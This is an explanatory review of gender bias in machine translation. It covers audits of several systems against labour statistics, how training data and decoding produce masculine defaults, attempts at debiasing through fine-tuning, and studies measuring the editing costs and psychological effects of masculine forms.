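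One translation used both genders for the same person. In "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice," TowerInstruct translated "dry" as the feminine *asciutta* and "nice" as the masculine *bravo*.

TowerInstruct made few errors when the English did identify a woman. It used the feminine for 104 such references and the masculine for 8, compared with 88 and 25 for mBART. These counts include only references the researchers could match to a gendered Italian word, but they suggest that ordinary sentences are easier than WinoMT's constructed ones.

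### Does the skew only mirror the workforce?

Prates and colleagues tested whether their results simply reflected the workforce, as when a system translates "engineer" as masculine if most engineers are men. Women made up 35.9% of workers on average across the occupations in the study, but only 11.8% of the translations had a female pronoun. Leaving out the neutral and unidentified cases raises the figure only to 16.6%.

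The French and Greek results differ even more from the labour statistics. Together, the published scores imply that the reference share of men, averaged over the test texts, was about 51% in France and 57% in Greece. Google Translate used the masculine in 96% of French translations and 98.5% of Greek ones. Most of the systems used the masculine for administrative and specialised secretaries in more than 80% of French translations, although more than 90% of these workers in France were women in 2023.

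Murillo and colleagues compared their translations with figures from the Basque public employment service. The last column of this table shows their average scores for Spanish, converted to percentages.

| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Masculine translations into Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 93% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 95% |

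The GRAPE scores rank the occupations differently. Housekeeper has by far the highest score, 23.4, while tailor has 12.4, even though the systems used the masculine more often for tailors. This is because the formula divides by the share of men, which is only 3.5% for housekeepers. At least one score is wrong, since the Spanish score for cashiers, 6.9, is higher than the formula allows when 13.2% of workers are men.

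The skew favours women in some occupations. In the 2018 audit, Google Translate used female pronouns for 8.6% of construction and extraction jobs, in which women made up 3.0% of workers. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, also found that it used "she" too often in the building industry. They had it translate sentences about 742 occupations from Hungarian in April 2020 and counted a pronoun as wrong if it did not match the gender of most Hungarian workers in that occupation. It wrote "he" for 67% of the occupations with mostly female workers and "she" for 14% of those with mostly male workers.

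Labour statistics have some influence on the output, or at least share a cause with it. In the Basque test, the correlation between the gender of the Spanish translations and the statistics was 0.49 for GPT-5, the highest of the fifteen systems. It was 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But a correlation doesn't show whether the overall share of masculine translations is right. A system that made 80% of nurses and 99% of engineers masculine could still have a high correlation, because it would make nurses feminine more often than engineers.

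Translations may follow people's ideas about who does a job more closely than who actually does it. Farkas and Németh asked 1,000 Hungarian adults to rate how masculine or feminine occupations seemed, with each person rating 20 of 100. Google Translate's pronoun contradicted the prevailing opinion for 20% of the occupations and the census for 30%. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also found slightly higher correlations with stereotypes than with employment, but this is weaker support because the differences were mostly below 0.1 and the stereotype ratings date from 1975.

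Studies differ on whether the genders in a translation system's output should match the workforce. Prates and colleagues assumed that the output should be no more unequal than society. Cho and colleagues preferred neutral wording or, failing that, as even a split between masculine and feminine as possible, because their sentences gave no indication of gender.

Farkas and Németh defended the workforce standard but noticed a difficulty with it. Suppose that 60% of the people in an occupation are women. A translator that reproduced this ratio would write "she" at random 60% of the time. Google Translate, however, gave the same answer each time, so the best it could do by their standard was to write "she" always. They call this the optimal deterministic translator and measure bias against it:

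B = (error of the system − optimal error) / optimal error

If 60% of the people in an occupation are women, always writing "she" misrepresents the 40% who are men, so the optimal error is 40. Always writing "he" has an error of 60, so the bias B is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians were women, but Google Translate wrote "he", so its bias was (73 − 27) / 27, or about 1.7.

By this measure, a system can have no bias and still turn a 60% majority into 100% of its output. Reproducing the workforce's ratio would avoid this, but it would get the gender of more individuals wrong. If the person is a random member of an occupation that is 60% women, always writing "she" is wrong 40% of the time. Writing "she" 60% of the time and "he" 40% of the time is wrong in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases, slightly better than the 50% for a coin toss.

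The workforce standard also depends on the choice of country. When Farkas and Németh replaced the Hungarian census with US statistics, which covered fewer occupations, the share of wrong pronouns rose from 35% to 44%. More fundamentally, labour statistics can show that a system exaggerates the imbalance between men and women, but not which pronoun is correct for a particular nurse mentioned in a letter, whose gender the writer may well know.

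### Neutral and non-binary forms

A translation can sometimes avoid choosing a gender, but in the French and Greek tests the systems left it unclear in fewer than 15% of cases on average. French writers who want to include everyone, or to refer to a non-binary person, can use the newer pronoun *iel* instead of *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she"), and nouns such as *ingénieur.e*. These forms are not standardised, and several spellings are in use.

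In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) tested whether language models produce inclusive French forms. Their test set contains 806 passages about 62 occupations, each in a masculine, feminine and inclusive version, which makes 2,418 pairs of English and French texts. In the inclusive English versions, any pronoun referring to the person is singular "they" or "their". The table shows how many translations of the 806 inclusive versions contained at least one inclusive French form.

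| Model | Plain request to translate | Request with added guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, 2 billion parameters | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0 | 86 |

The added guidance described the model as free of gender bias and friendly to LGBTQA+ people, and it listed some inclusive French forms. But it told the model to use these forms only on explicit request, and otherwise to use the usual masculine or feminine. Jourdan and colleagues added this restriction because the models had started to make every sentence neutral. The figures in the last column may therefore understate what the models can do, since "they" in an English sentence is not an explicit request.

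Scoring against all 806 is also too strict. Five of the 13 passages for each occupation, or 310 in total, contain no gender cue in English, so their inclusive version is identical to the other two and doesn't indicate that the test expects an inclusive form. Even if all 86 of Llama 3.3's inclusive translations came from the remaining 496, its success rate on those would be only 17%.

Some of the failures came from treating singular "they" as a plural. In 246 sentences where "they" was explicitly singular, Gemma2 mostly wrote a plural pronoun, usually *ils*. Added guidance reduced this, but nearly half of the translations still used a plural. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the sentences do allow a plural reading. The other models often did worse. A model may also read "they" as a plural in tests that use the word to remove gender from a sentence.

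### Showing both forms

A service can also give the user both a feminine and a masculine translation, as Google Translate began to do for some input in December 2018. It offered no non-binary option. In the announcement, which Prates and colleagues quote, Google explained that a system limited to one translation "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed", for example by making "doctor" masculine and "nurse" feminine.

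Google extended the display to Hungarian in 2020, while Farkas and Németh were preparing their study. A user who entered *ő egy orvos* ("he or she is a doctor") then saw both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The feature worked only for single sentences, so a user who entered several sentences or a whole document still got one pronoun for each sentence. It was not available for translations from Hungarian into Spanish or French.

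A sentence about one person whose gender is open needs two translations, and each further such person doubles the number. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give an example in which Google Translate translates an English sentence about six people walking into a bar, each identified only by occupation. The Greek translation made the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner feminine, and the doctor, the plumber and the CEO masculine. Six people allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, too many to list on a screen.

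Researchers at Apple and the University of Southern California proposed a more flexible method in July 2024. According to Slator's *Apple and USC Propose Solution for Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, the method identifies each person whose gender is ambiguous and offers alternatives covering all gender combinations, so the user can choose.

None of the audits described here measures how much such displays help. Prates and colleagues collected their translations before Google introduced the feature, and Farkas and Németh used the document function, which did not have it. The 2025 and 2026 tests of Google Translate used software interfaces and analysed a single translation of each text, so they don't show how often a visitor to the website sees two versions.

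The results for chatbots are similarly limited because Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues told Claude 3.5 to return only the translated text, and Jourdan and colleagues gave their models much the same instruction. Without that restriction, a chatbot could point out that the gender is unknown, offer both forms or ask the user which to use.

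## Training data, default choices and attempts to shift them

Translation models learn from text in which men appear more often than women, and researchers commonly trace the masculine default to that imbalance. The size of the imbalance depends on what one counts. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) found that women spoke only 32% to 33% of the sentences in each of the ten language pairs they used from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates with translations. The speaker's gender affects the wording in French, where "I am happy" is *je suis heureux* for a man and *je suis heureuse* for a woman.

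In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) counted nouns for people in 100,000 web documents per language. They started from about 30 English nouns, such as "man", "mother" and "person", and had translators find the equivalents in other languages. On average, masculine nouns made up 0.260% of all words and feminine nouns 0.212%, though the two were almost even in English. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) looked only at words that describe the speaker, such as Italian *diventato* and *diventata* ("become"), in MuST-C, a collection of recorded talks.

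| Unit counted | Text | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, by speaker | Europarl, ten language pairs | 67% to 68% |
| Nouns for people and relatives | Web pages, average across languages | 55% |
| Nouns for people and relatives | Web pages in English | 49% |
| Words describing the speaker | MuST-C in Spanish, French and Italian | 68% to 71% |

The even count for English does not rule out a skew in the target language, where masculine words often also cover people of unspecified gender. Spanish *abuelos* can mean "grandfathers" or "grandparents", and Muller and colleagues list it as both masculine and unspecified. In Spanish, French and Italian, masculine nouns outnumbered feminine ones in all three collections they examined. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which presents a speech and text translation model, also reports a masculine majority in most of the English collections it checked, using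 a list that includes pronouns. None of these counts isolates occupations, so they give only a rough idea of how often *il pilota* and *la pilota* appear in a model's training data.

### How a majority becomes a default

During training, a translation model predicts each token of a human translation from the source sentence and the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to make this loss smaller. Suppose the context offers no clue to gender and the masculine article follows in 70% of cases. If the model gives the masculine a probability of *q*, its average loss is:

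loss = −0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the masculine a probability *q* of 0.7. An even split would give a loss of 0.69, and a masculine probability of 99% would give 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text but not beyond them. At 70%, the masculine logit is higher than the feminine one by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

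The masculine's initial lead also affects sentences that contain a clue to gender. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply the initial odds of 7 to 3 by the strength of the clue. If a clue is twice as common in sentences about women, the odds become 7 to 6, and the masculine is still more likely, at 54%. If the clue is twice as common in sentences about men, the odds become 14 to 3, or 82%. A model that applies Bayes' rule correctly can therefore still choose the masculine when the sentence contains a weak feminine clue.

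The pronoun "she" is a much stronger clue, and a model that used it fully would easily overcome a lead of 0.85. Uneven data can therefore explain errors on sentences like those in WinoMT only if the model also fails to connect the pronoun with the occupation or gives the pronoun too little weight.

### Choosing the most probable translation

If a model gives the masculine form a probability of 70% and the feminine 30%, it will write the masculine 70% of the time when it samples words according to their probabilities, and every time when it always chooses the most probable word. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, gives results between these two when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70% becomes 84%. At 0.2, the setting Rescigno and colleagues used for TowerInstruct, it becomes 99%.

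Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the best complete one. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared beam search with random sampling for German to English. Where the human translation had "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never did the reverse.

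Part of that gap may exist because the beam-search model had less opportunity to learn when to write "she". To compare translations of equal quality, Roberts and colleagues matched the two systems on BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, by stopping the beam-search model's training after a third of one pass through the data.

A second comparison avoids the problem by using only fully trained models. Lower temperatures and beam search again reduced the share of female pronouns in English, but they increased it in translation from English to German. German *sie* is more frequent than *er* ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or, with a capital, "you". Both methods therefore amplified whichever pronoun was more common, as the arithmetic predicts. Sampling is not a practical solution, however, because beam search improved the fully trained model by 14 BLEU points.

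Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, used WinoMT to test whether the correct gender often appears among the candidates that beam search rejects. They took the 20 best translations of each sentence, used a separate coreference program to find the person the pronoun referred to, and selected a translation that gave that person the pronoun's gender. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 72.9% in German, from 46.4% to 60.2% in Spanish and from 46.8% to 57.8% in Hebrew, with no change to the translation model. In many sentences, then, the model had given the correct form a fairly high probability but ranked another translation above it.

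### Evidence for a masculine default inside models

Output counts cannot show whether a model treats the two genders differently inside. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, approached this by splitting a prediction into contributions. They studied an English language model trained on Wikipedia, an LSTM, which is an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running state forward. Their method picks a word and divides the state at every step into a part that comes from that word and a part that comes from everything else. The final logit is then a sum:

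logit = contribution of the chosen word + contribution of the other words + constant

The network's internal functions are not simple sums, so the method averages each input's effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. A variant ignores the word vectors and measures only the effect of the model's fixed terms, which are the numbers it adds regardless of the sentence.

Jumelet and colleagues applied this to sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 for each combination of male and female subject and object. They also built a parallel set with stereotyped job titles. The masculine appeared to be hard-coded in the model's weights, while gender information in the words mattered mainly for feminine predictions. Singular and plural verbs showed the same asymmetry, with the singular as the default. They call this default reasoning, meaning that the model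 produces one category unless the words supply evidence for the other.

This was an English model with no translation task, and its architecture is now rare. Manna and colleagues saw the same pattern in translation output, where the word for a female mechanic stayed masculine, but output alone cannot show that the mechanism is the same.

Conti and colleagues came closer to isolating a default in translation. They used speech translation models, which can detect the speaker's gender from the voice, and replaced the encoder's output to the decoder with zeros. The decoder then had to choose between forms such as the masculine *diventato* and the feminine *diventata* without any information from the audio. In a transformer, its average masculine preference was 74% to 81%, above the 68% to 71% in the training data. In models with a Conformer encoder, it was only 63% to 64%, although their training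 data had nearly the same skew. The skew in the training data therefore does not by itself determine how strong the default is.

With the audio restored, the transformer often overcame this preference for the masculine. In one instance of *diventata*, the masculine form made up 57% of the training data and the decoder alone gave it 85%, but the full model gave the feminine 99%. Masking the most influential parts of the recording reversed 61% of the feminine choices in Spanish but only 19% of the masculine ones, which fits the idea that feminine choices depend more on evidence.

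Conti and colleagues also conclude that the models learned a general masculine preference rather than copying each word's frequency. In Spanish, 173 of the transformer's 197 feminine outputs were words whose masculine form was more common in training. This is weaker support than it seems, because the voice could have overridden a word-by-word default just as well as a general one. The zeros are also an input the decoder never received in training. Still, the experiment places at least some masculine preference in the decoder of these models, though it doesn't identify which part of the decoder holds it.

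Researchers have also studied when such preferences form. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small LSTM on English Wikipedia and examined it throughout training. Its representation of gender went through distinct phases and became concentrated in a shrinking part of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the network. Altering those vectors reduced the model's gender bias on a task of judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. Van der Wal's doctoral thesis, *Taking a Step Back* (2026), extends the analysis to transformers.

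A similar intervention had little effect in translation. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested versions of OPUS-MT in which an earlier method had removed gender associations from the encoder's vectors for occupations. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. The method covered only occupations that the model stores as a single token, but the result does not suggest that the default gender choice comes mainly from those vectors.

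Researchers also drew 128 random translations of each sentence to see how much the gender varied. Ideally, a model would be nearly certain of the gender after "she" and undecided after "they". Models that were accurate with pronouns that made the gender clear were not reliably undecided with "they". Removing gender associations affected the two situations independently, so an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

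### Changing the training data

In an early attempt to supply the missing information, Vanmassenhove and colleagues put the speaker's gender in front of every English sentence in Europarl, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...", and trained new models. The BLEU score for French rose from 37.82 to 39.26. Scores for Italian and Danish rose by about 0.3 points, the Spanish score did not change significantly, and the Finnish score fell by almost half a point.

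For French sentences containing "I", the gain was 1.25 points with female speakers and 0.66 with male speakers. Better gender agreement explains only part of the gain. The tagged model corrected *heureux* to *heureuse* for a woman, but many improvements involved other word choices, such as the verb for "think". The tag describes only the speaker, so it would not help with a pilot whom the speaker mentions.

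Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, tried to change already trained models with very little data. They wrote two sentences for each of 194 occupations, on the pattern "The [occupation] finished [his/her] work", and paired these 388 sentences with translations into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They then fine-tuned the models, continuing their training on this set. The German model had originally been trained on 17.6 million sentence pairs.

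Saunders and Byrne compared their 388 handwritten sentences with counterfactual data, which add a gender-swapped copy of existing sentences. Swapping "he" and "she" in English is easy, but the translation needs new articles, nouns and adjectives too. They had the original model translate the swapped sentences, so any wrongly masculine forms it produced could enter the new training data. The handwritten sentences gave much larger and more consistent improvements than the counterfactual data, in a small fraction of the training time.

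General translation quality fell, however, because a model that trains on a narrow set of sentences tends to lose earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One countermeasure adds a penalty to the loss:

new loss = loss on the balanced set + λ Σ *F*ⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ* is the original value of a parameter, θⱼ its new value, and *F*ⱼ an estimate of how much the original task depends on it. The penalty is larger for changes to important parameters, and λ sets its overall strength. The penalty limited the loss of quality but did not remove the trade-off.

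Their other solution keeps both models. The original model translates the sentence, a program lists versions of that translation with different genders, and the fine-tuned model chooses among them. This raised WinoMT accuracy by up to 30% with no loss in BLEU. Saunders and colleagues later repeated the procedure and compared it with their own method of selecting from a list. In the second row below, that list contains gender variants of the original model's first translation.

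| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Original model, selection by pronoun from 20 variants | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuned model chooses the gender | 79.4% | 62.2% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning combined with selection from 20 candidates | 83.6% | 73.9% | 62.9% |

The third row supports the view that training data influence the bias, since training on new data changed it. It does not establish that the original imbalance caused the original errors. The 388 new sentences can hardly offset the imbalance in the original 17.6 million, and the method in the second row is slightly more accurate with no new training, though it relies on an outside program to interpret the pronoun.

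These scores also don't show whether fine-tuning reduced the model's default preference for masculine forms or, as with TowerPlus, made the model follow the pronoun better despite that preference. Measuring both MPA and Prior Bias before and after fine-tuning a model on balanced data would be more informative than measuring accuracy alone.

Others have looked for gender-balanced sentences in existing text. According to the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Costa-jussà and de Jorge fine-tuned on such sentences in 2020 and mixed in general text to prevent forgetting.

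### Newer attempts with language models

Manna and colleagues, citing the 2025 review *A Decade of Gender Bias in Machine Translation* by Savoldi and colleagues, write that existing methods for reducing gender bias are only partially effective and difficult to scale to modern systems. General training for translation has improved the use of pronouns, but attempts aimed specifically at gender have had mixed results.

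The easiest approach is to ask for a gender in the prompt. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) tested this with LLaMA, an early open language model, and used a score called BLEURT to measure how similar its output was to masculine and feminine human translations. In Catalan, asking for the feminine raised similarity to the feminine version from 0.78 to 0.82. Asking for the masculine changed little, because the model's ordinary output already resembled the masculine version. In Romanian, asking for the feminine lowered similarity even to the feminine version, from 0.81 to 0.80.

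Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow such requests, but the skill may depend on their wording. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for translation, mixing in 800 examples about gender and 800 general instructions. The model then scored 77.9 for producing the requested gender in Spanish and 83.5 in German. With a different gender prompt, the scores were 17.5 and 7.0. Spanish BLEU was also lower, at 43.7 instead of 52.9.

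Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, reported a much larger gain for translation into English from languages without gendered pronouns, such as Finnish and Turkish. After fine-tuning on 5,430 examples, mBART-50 scored 87.6% on their test, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. The comparison depends heavily on the expected answers, because the test accepts only the pronoun "one" when the context leaves the gender open. For example, after a sentence about the religions of a king and a queen, the expected translation continues "One is helpful and kind."

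Few English writers would put it that way, and "they" counts as wrong. About 60% of the sentences in the full collection are of this type. On the rest, where the context points to "he" or "she", GPT-4 did slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Much of the gain therefore came from learning an unusual convention. Fine-tuning also lowered quality on ordinary text in all six source languages, by 0.14 to 0.21 on the COMET metric.

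*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) used 2,488 human-written translation examples for gender-inclusive Polish and found mixed benefits. It describes the examples, drawn from European legal acts, as too few and too uniform for high-quality translation into inclusive Polish.

Preference tuning might also shift a model's default gender choices. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the original model. For a sentence that calls a pilot "she", *la pilota* could be the chosen translation and *il pilota* the rejected one, but there seems to be no published study of DPO aimed at gender in translation. Rescigno and colleagues describe GenderAlign, a 2024 collection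 of dialogues for this kind of training, which reduced bias on several tests of language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also applies DPO to gender in general language models.

Developers who build preference pairs automatically need a reliable way to decide which translation is better, and current quality metrics may not provide one. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) examined metrics that rate a translation without comparing it to a human one. When the English left the gender open, most of them scored the masculine translation significantly higher than the feminine one, although both were correct. In two families of metrics, the larger versions favored masculine translations more strongly. Most metrics also rated gender-neutral translations below gendered ones. Training on pairs chosen by such a metric could reinforce the masculine default even if the original text were gender-balanced.

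## Studies of who is harmed and how

Researchers usually divide the harm from biased translations into representational and allocational harm. A system causes representational harm when it portrays a social group less favourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. It causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) used this distinction to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology.

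When a translated story on an Italian news site calls a woman pilot *il pilota*, the harm is representational, because readers see one fewer woman in the profession. If the same woman has her CV translated and has to spend an evening correcting masculine forms, or loses an interview because of them, the harm is allocational.

Researchers disagree about the boundary between representational and allocational harms. Blodgett and colleagues classify a system's worse performance for one group as a representational harm. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, classify it as allocational because they regard a good translation as a resource in itself.

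Whether a harm is classed as representational or allocational affects how much a critic has to prove. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right. On that view, translating a woman as a man is harmful even if it has no further consequences. Claims about lost time, money or jobs do need evidence. In Blodgett and colleagues' survey, 30 papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

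### What it costs to correct the gender

Savoldi and colleagues set out to measure the harm from gender bias in translation. They first reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those 24, people judged the output but did not take part as users.

Their own study had 88 participants, 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students, who corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The instructions limited them to essential corrections and stated whether the person in the text should be a woman or a man. Each sample had 250 English sentences. For each sentence, one participant corrected the translation into the feminine and another corrected it into the masculine. Everyone worked on both genders, in blocks of about 15 sentences, so slow or tired editors affected both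 about equally.

One sample came from Wikipedia biographies in which the English text specifies the person's gender, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore". In the other samples, the English text doesn't specify gender. These came from Wikipedia or from talks in which the speakers refer to themselves, as in "I immediately began to doubt myself". The edit rate in the table is the number of changes per 100 words.

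| Sample | Editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edit rate, feminine | Edit rate, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | Professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, open, talks | Professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, open, Wikipedia | Professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, open, Wikipedia | Professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
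| German, open, Wikipedia | Professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, open, Wikipedia | Students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The paper's introduction says four times as many, but its averages of 12.74 and 3.98 give 3.2. The students ignored most other flaws and changed almost nothing but gendered words, so their figures come closest to the effect of gender alone.

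The first row matters most because it is the only one where the gender was clear from the English. Even there, the feminine versions took 36% more time and 58% more edits. In the other samples, the masculine was an acceptable translation, and the extra work arose because the person happened to be a woman.

The time figures probably exaggerate the gap, because Savoldi and colleagues counted zero time for every sentence an editor left unchanged, even though the editor had to read it. The edit counts don't have this problem. On average, editors left 186 of the 250 masculine sentences unchanged, compared with 29 of the feminine ones. If each unchanged sentence took ten seconds to check, the feminine work would take about 54% longer than the masculine, compared with the published average of 116%.

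Savoldi and colleagues also estimated whether the customer or the translator would bear the cost of the extra editing. Under one common pricing scheme, a translator earns 35% of the normal word rate if the edit rate is below 10, and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. The edit rate averaged 10.92 for the feminine versions and 4.60 for the masculine across the three professional Italian samples. For 5,629 words at a normal rate of €0.09, the customer would pay €202.63 for the feminine version, 14% more than the €177.30 for the masculine. Under a flat rate, both would cost €177.30 and the translator would do the extra work unpaid.

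The 14% depends heavily on where the scheme sets its threshold. In two of the three samples, the feminine edit rate was just over 8, so a customer buying either sample alone would pay the same for both genders. The translator loses out under either scheme, because the recorded editing time on these samples was 78% longer for the feminine versions.

Automatic scores would not have revealed this extra editing effort. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the gap in editing effort with the gap between BLEU scores calculated against feminine and masculine human translations. The two gaps were only weakly correlated (−0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time), so narrowing the BLEU gap would not necessarily leave women with less to correct.

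The study used professionals to simulate users. They knew both languages and had been told what to look for, whereas a woman who cannot read German may not notice that her biography describes a man. Savoldi and colleagues therefore consider their results conservative. However, the results are high for everyday use because every test sentence contained a gendered reference to a person, which is common in CVs but not in many other texts. The study also tested only Google Translate, not chatbots that let a user ask for a particular gender.

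### Which errors reach readers

A more ambitious claim is that biased translations strengthen stereotypes in their readers. Rescigno and colleagues write that masculine defaults reinforce bias, and Manna and colleagues warned in 2025 of representational and allocational harm, but neither group tested these effects. For the claim to hold, the translations have to reach readers, the masculine forms have to make those readers think of men, and these thoughts have to influence what they decide or want. In some versions of the claim, published translations also become training data and make later systems worse.

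The correction study provides evidence about the start of this chain. In the raw output, 226 of the 250 Italian sentences from talks needed at least one change to suit a woman, compared with 58 to suit a man. However, Savoldi and colleagues did not measure how much raw output people publish. Their participants also knew the intended gender, whereas a translator who receives "I immediately began to doubt myself" with no name attached has no reason to question a masculine form.

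Readers can sometimes correct the error themselves, because a photograph, a first name or a feminine adjective later in the sentence may show that *il pilota* is a woman. In the earlier example of the male housekeeper, however, nothing in the Italian would alert a reader. An experiment with translated texts could measure how often readers notice, but Savoldi and colleagues leave unnoticed errors to future work.

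### Masculine words and the people they bring to mind

The evidence for the next step comes from psychology experiments on text that people wrote. German speakers often use a masculine plural such as *Politiker* for politicians of any gender, which is called the generic masculine. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these experiments, tested whether this form makes people think of men.

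Twelve laboratories asked 2,697 German speakers to name three celebrities in each of several categories, supposedly to test their knowledge of the media. Some participants read the masculine *Politiker*, others the pair *Politikerinnen und Politiker* ("female and male politicians"), and others *PolitikerInnen*, in which a capital I signals that the word includes both. The main analysis, which repeated a 2001 experiment, covered 1,479 of the participants and four categories, so each person gave 12 names. On average, participants named 2.47 women after reading the masculine, 3.6 after the pair and 5.52 after the capital I.

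A fourth group, who read neutral wording such as "three persons in the domain of politics", named only about 19% more women than those who read the masculine. When Brohmer and colleagues left out 127 people who had taken the masculine to mean only men or the capital I to mean only women, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That exclusion is debatable, because taking *Politiker* to mean only men is one of the effects being studied. But it seems that most participants thought mainly of men whether the wording was neutral or masculine, and that naming women explicitly changed this.

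For much translation from English, the relevant comparison is with neutral wording. A system that translates "politicians" as *Politiker* replaces a neutral word with a masculine one, and the experiment suggests that this makes women slightly less visible. A system that used both the masculine and feminine forms would make women more visible than the English does.

Other research mostly agrees that masculine forms favour men. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (2021), a Dutch eye-tracking study, describes the effect as consistent for nouns in German, French and Norwegian. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men than for Women?*, a study of Polish, reaches a similar conclusion about nouns and pronouns but also cites two studies that found no effect.

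Critics dispute what such experiments measure. Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, describe a well-known experiment in which people read a sentence about a group, such as social workers, and judged whether a second sentence about "the women" or "the men" could follow. German and French readers accepted "the men" more often and more quickly. The linguists Trutkowski and Weiß object that a feminine phrase after a masculine noun is a grammatical mismatch, which could slow readers down regardless of whom they picture. This objection mostly does not apply to the celebrity task, because participants can write down a woman's name without making it agree grammatically with another word.

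Critics also point to context. Worldcrunch's *A Cold German Takedown of Gender Inclusive Language* argues that masculine nouns bring men to mind less often than campaigners claim, and that experiments tend to neglect the factors that affect this. Bröder and Rosar (2025), in *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, found some support for that argument. Their German participants were more likely to include women when a masculine noun was plural or named a stereotypically female role, such as kindergarten teacher. They were less likely to do so for words like *Programmierer* ("programmer"), especially in the singular. Sentences like those in WinoMT mostly lack the features that led participants to include women, because they refer to one person at a time and many of the occupations are stereotypically male.

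The most basic objection is that the masculine is correct. Some linguists hold that *Bäcker* ("baker") has both a general meaning that includes women and a narrower one that refers only to men, and Hetjens and Hartmann confirm that the masculine is still by far the most common way to refer to mixed groups. A translator who follows this convention has made no mistake. Rescigno and colleagues disagree and annotate such forms as masculine.

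The generic masculine covers groups and people whose gender is unknown, so it does little to justify translating "The pilot said she was tired" with *il pilota*, where the pilot is a particular woman. That error gives readers false information about an individual, and the experiments on generic forms do not measure its effect. Readers may well believe the false information, but whether many such errors change their picture of pilots in general is a separate question.

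### Judgements about jobs

Most of the evidence on what happens next comes from studies of job advertisements, which again don't involve machine translation. In *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women's anticipated ostracism*, Rosenberger and Claypool (2023) gave 176 women at a US university an English job description that referred to employees as either "he" or "he or she". On a seven-point scale, those who read "he" expected to be excluded more by colleagues (5.08 compared with 3.34) and to be less motivated at work (3.63 compared with 4.65).

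These differences are large, but they concern feelings about an imaginary job. Rosenberger and Claypool acknowledge that a generic "he" is now rare enough in English that some participants could have guessed the purpose of the study. They also summarise two experiments on job titles. In one, masculine wording in an advertisement made women seem less suitable than men for a chief executive position. In the other, girls showed more interest in occupations when they read both the feminine and the masculine title.

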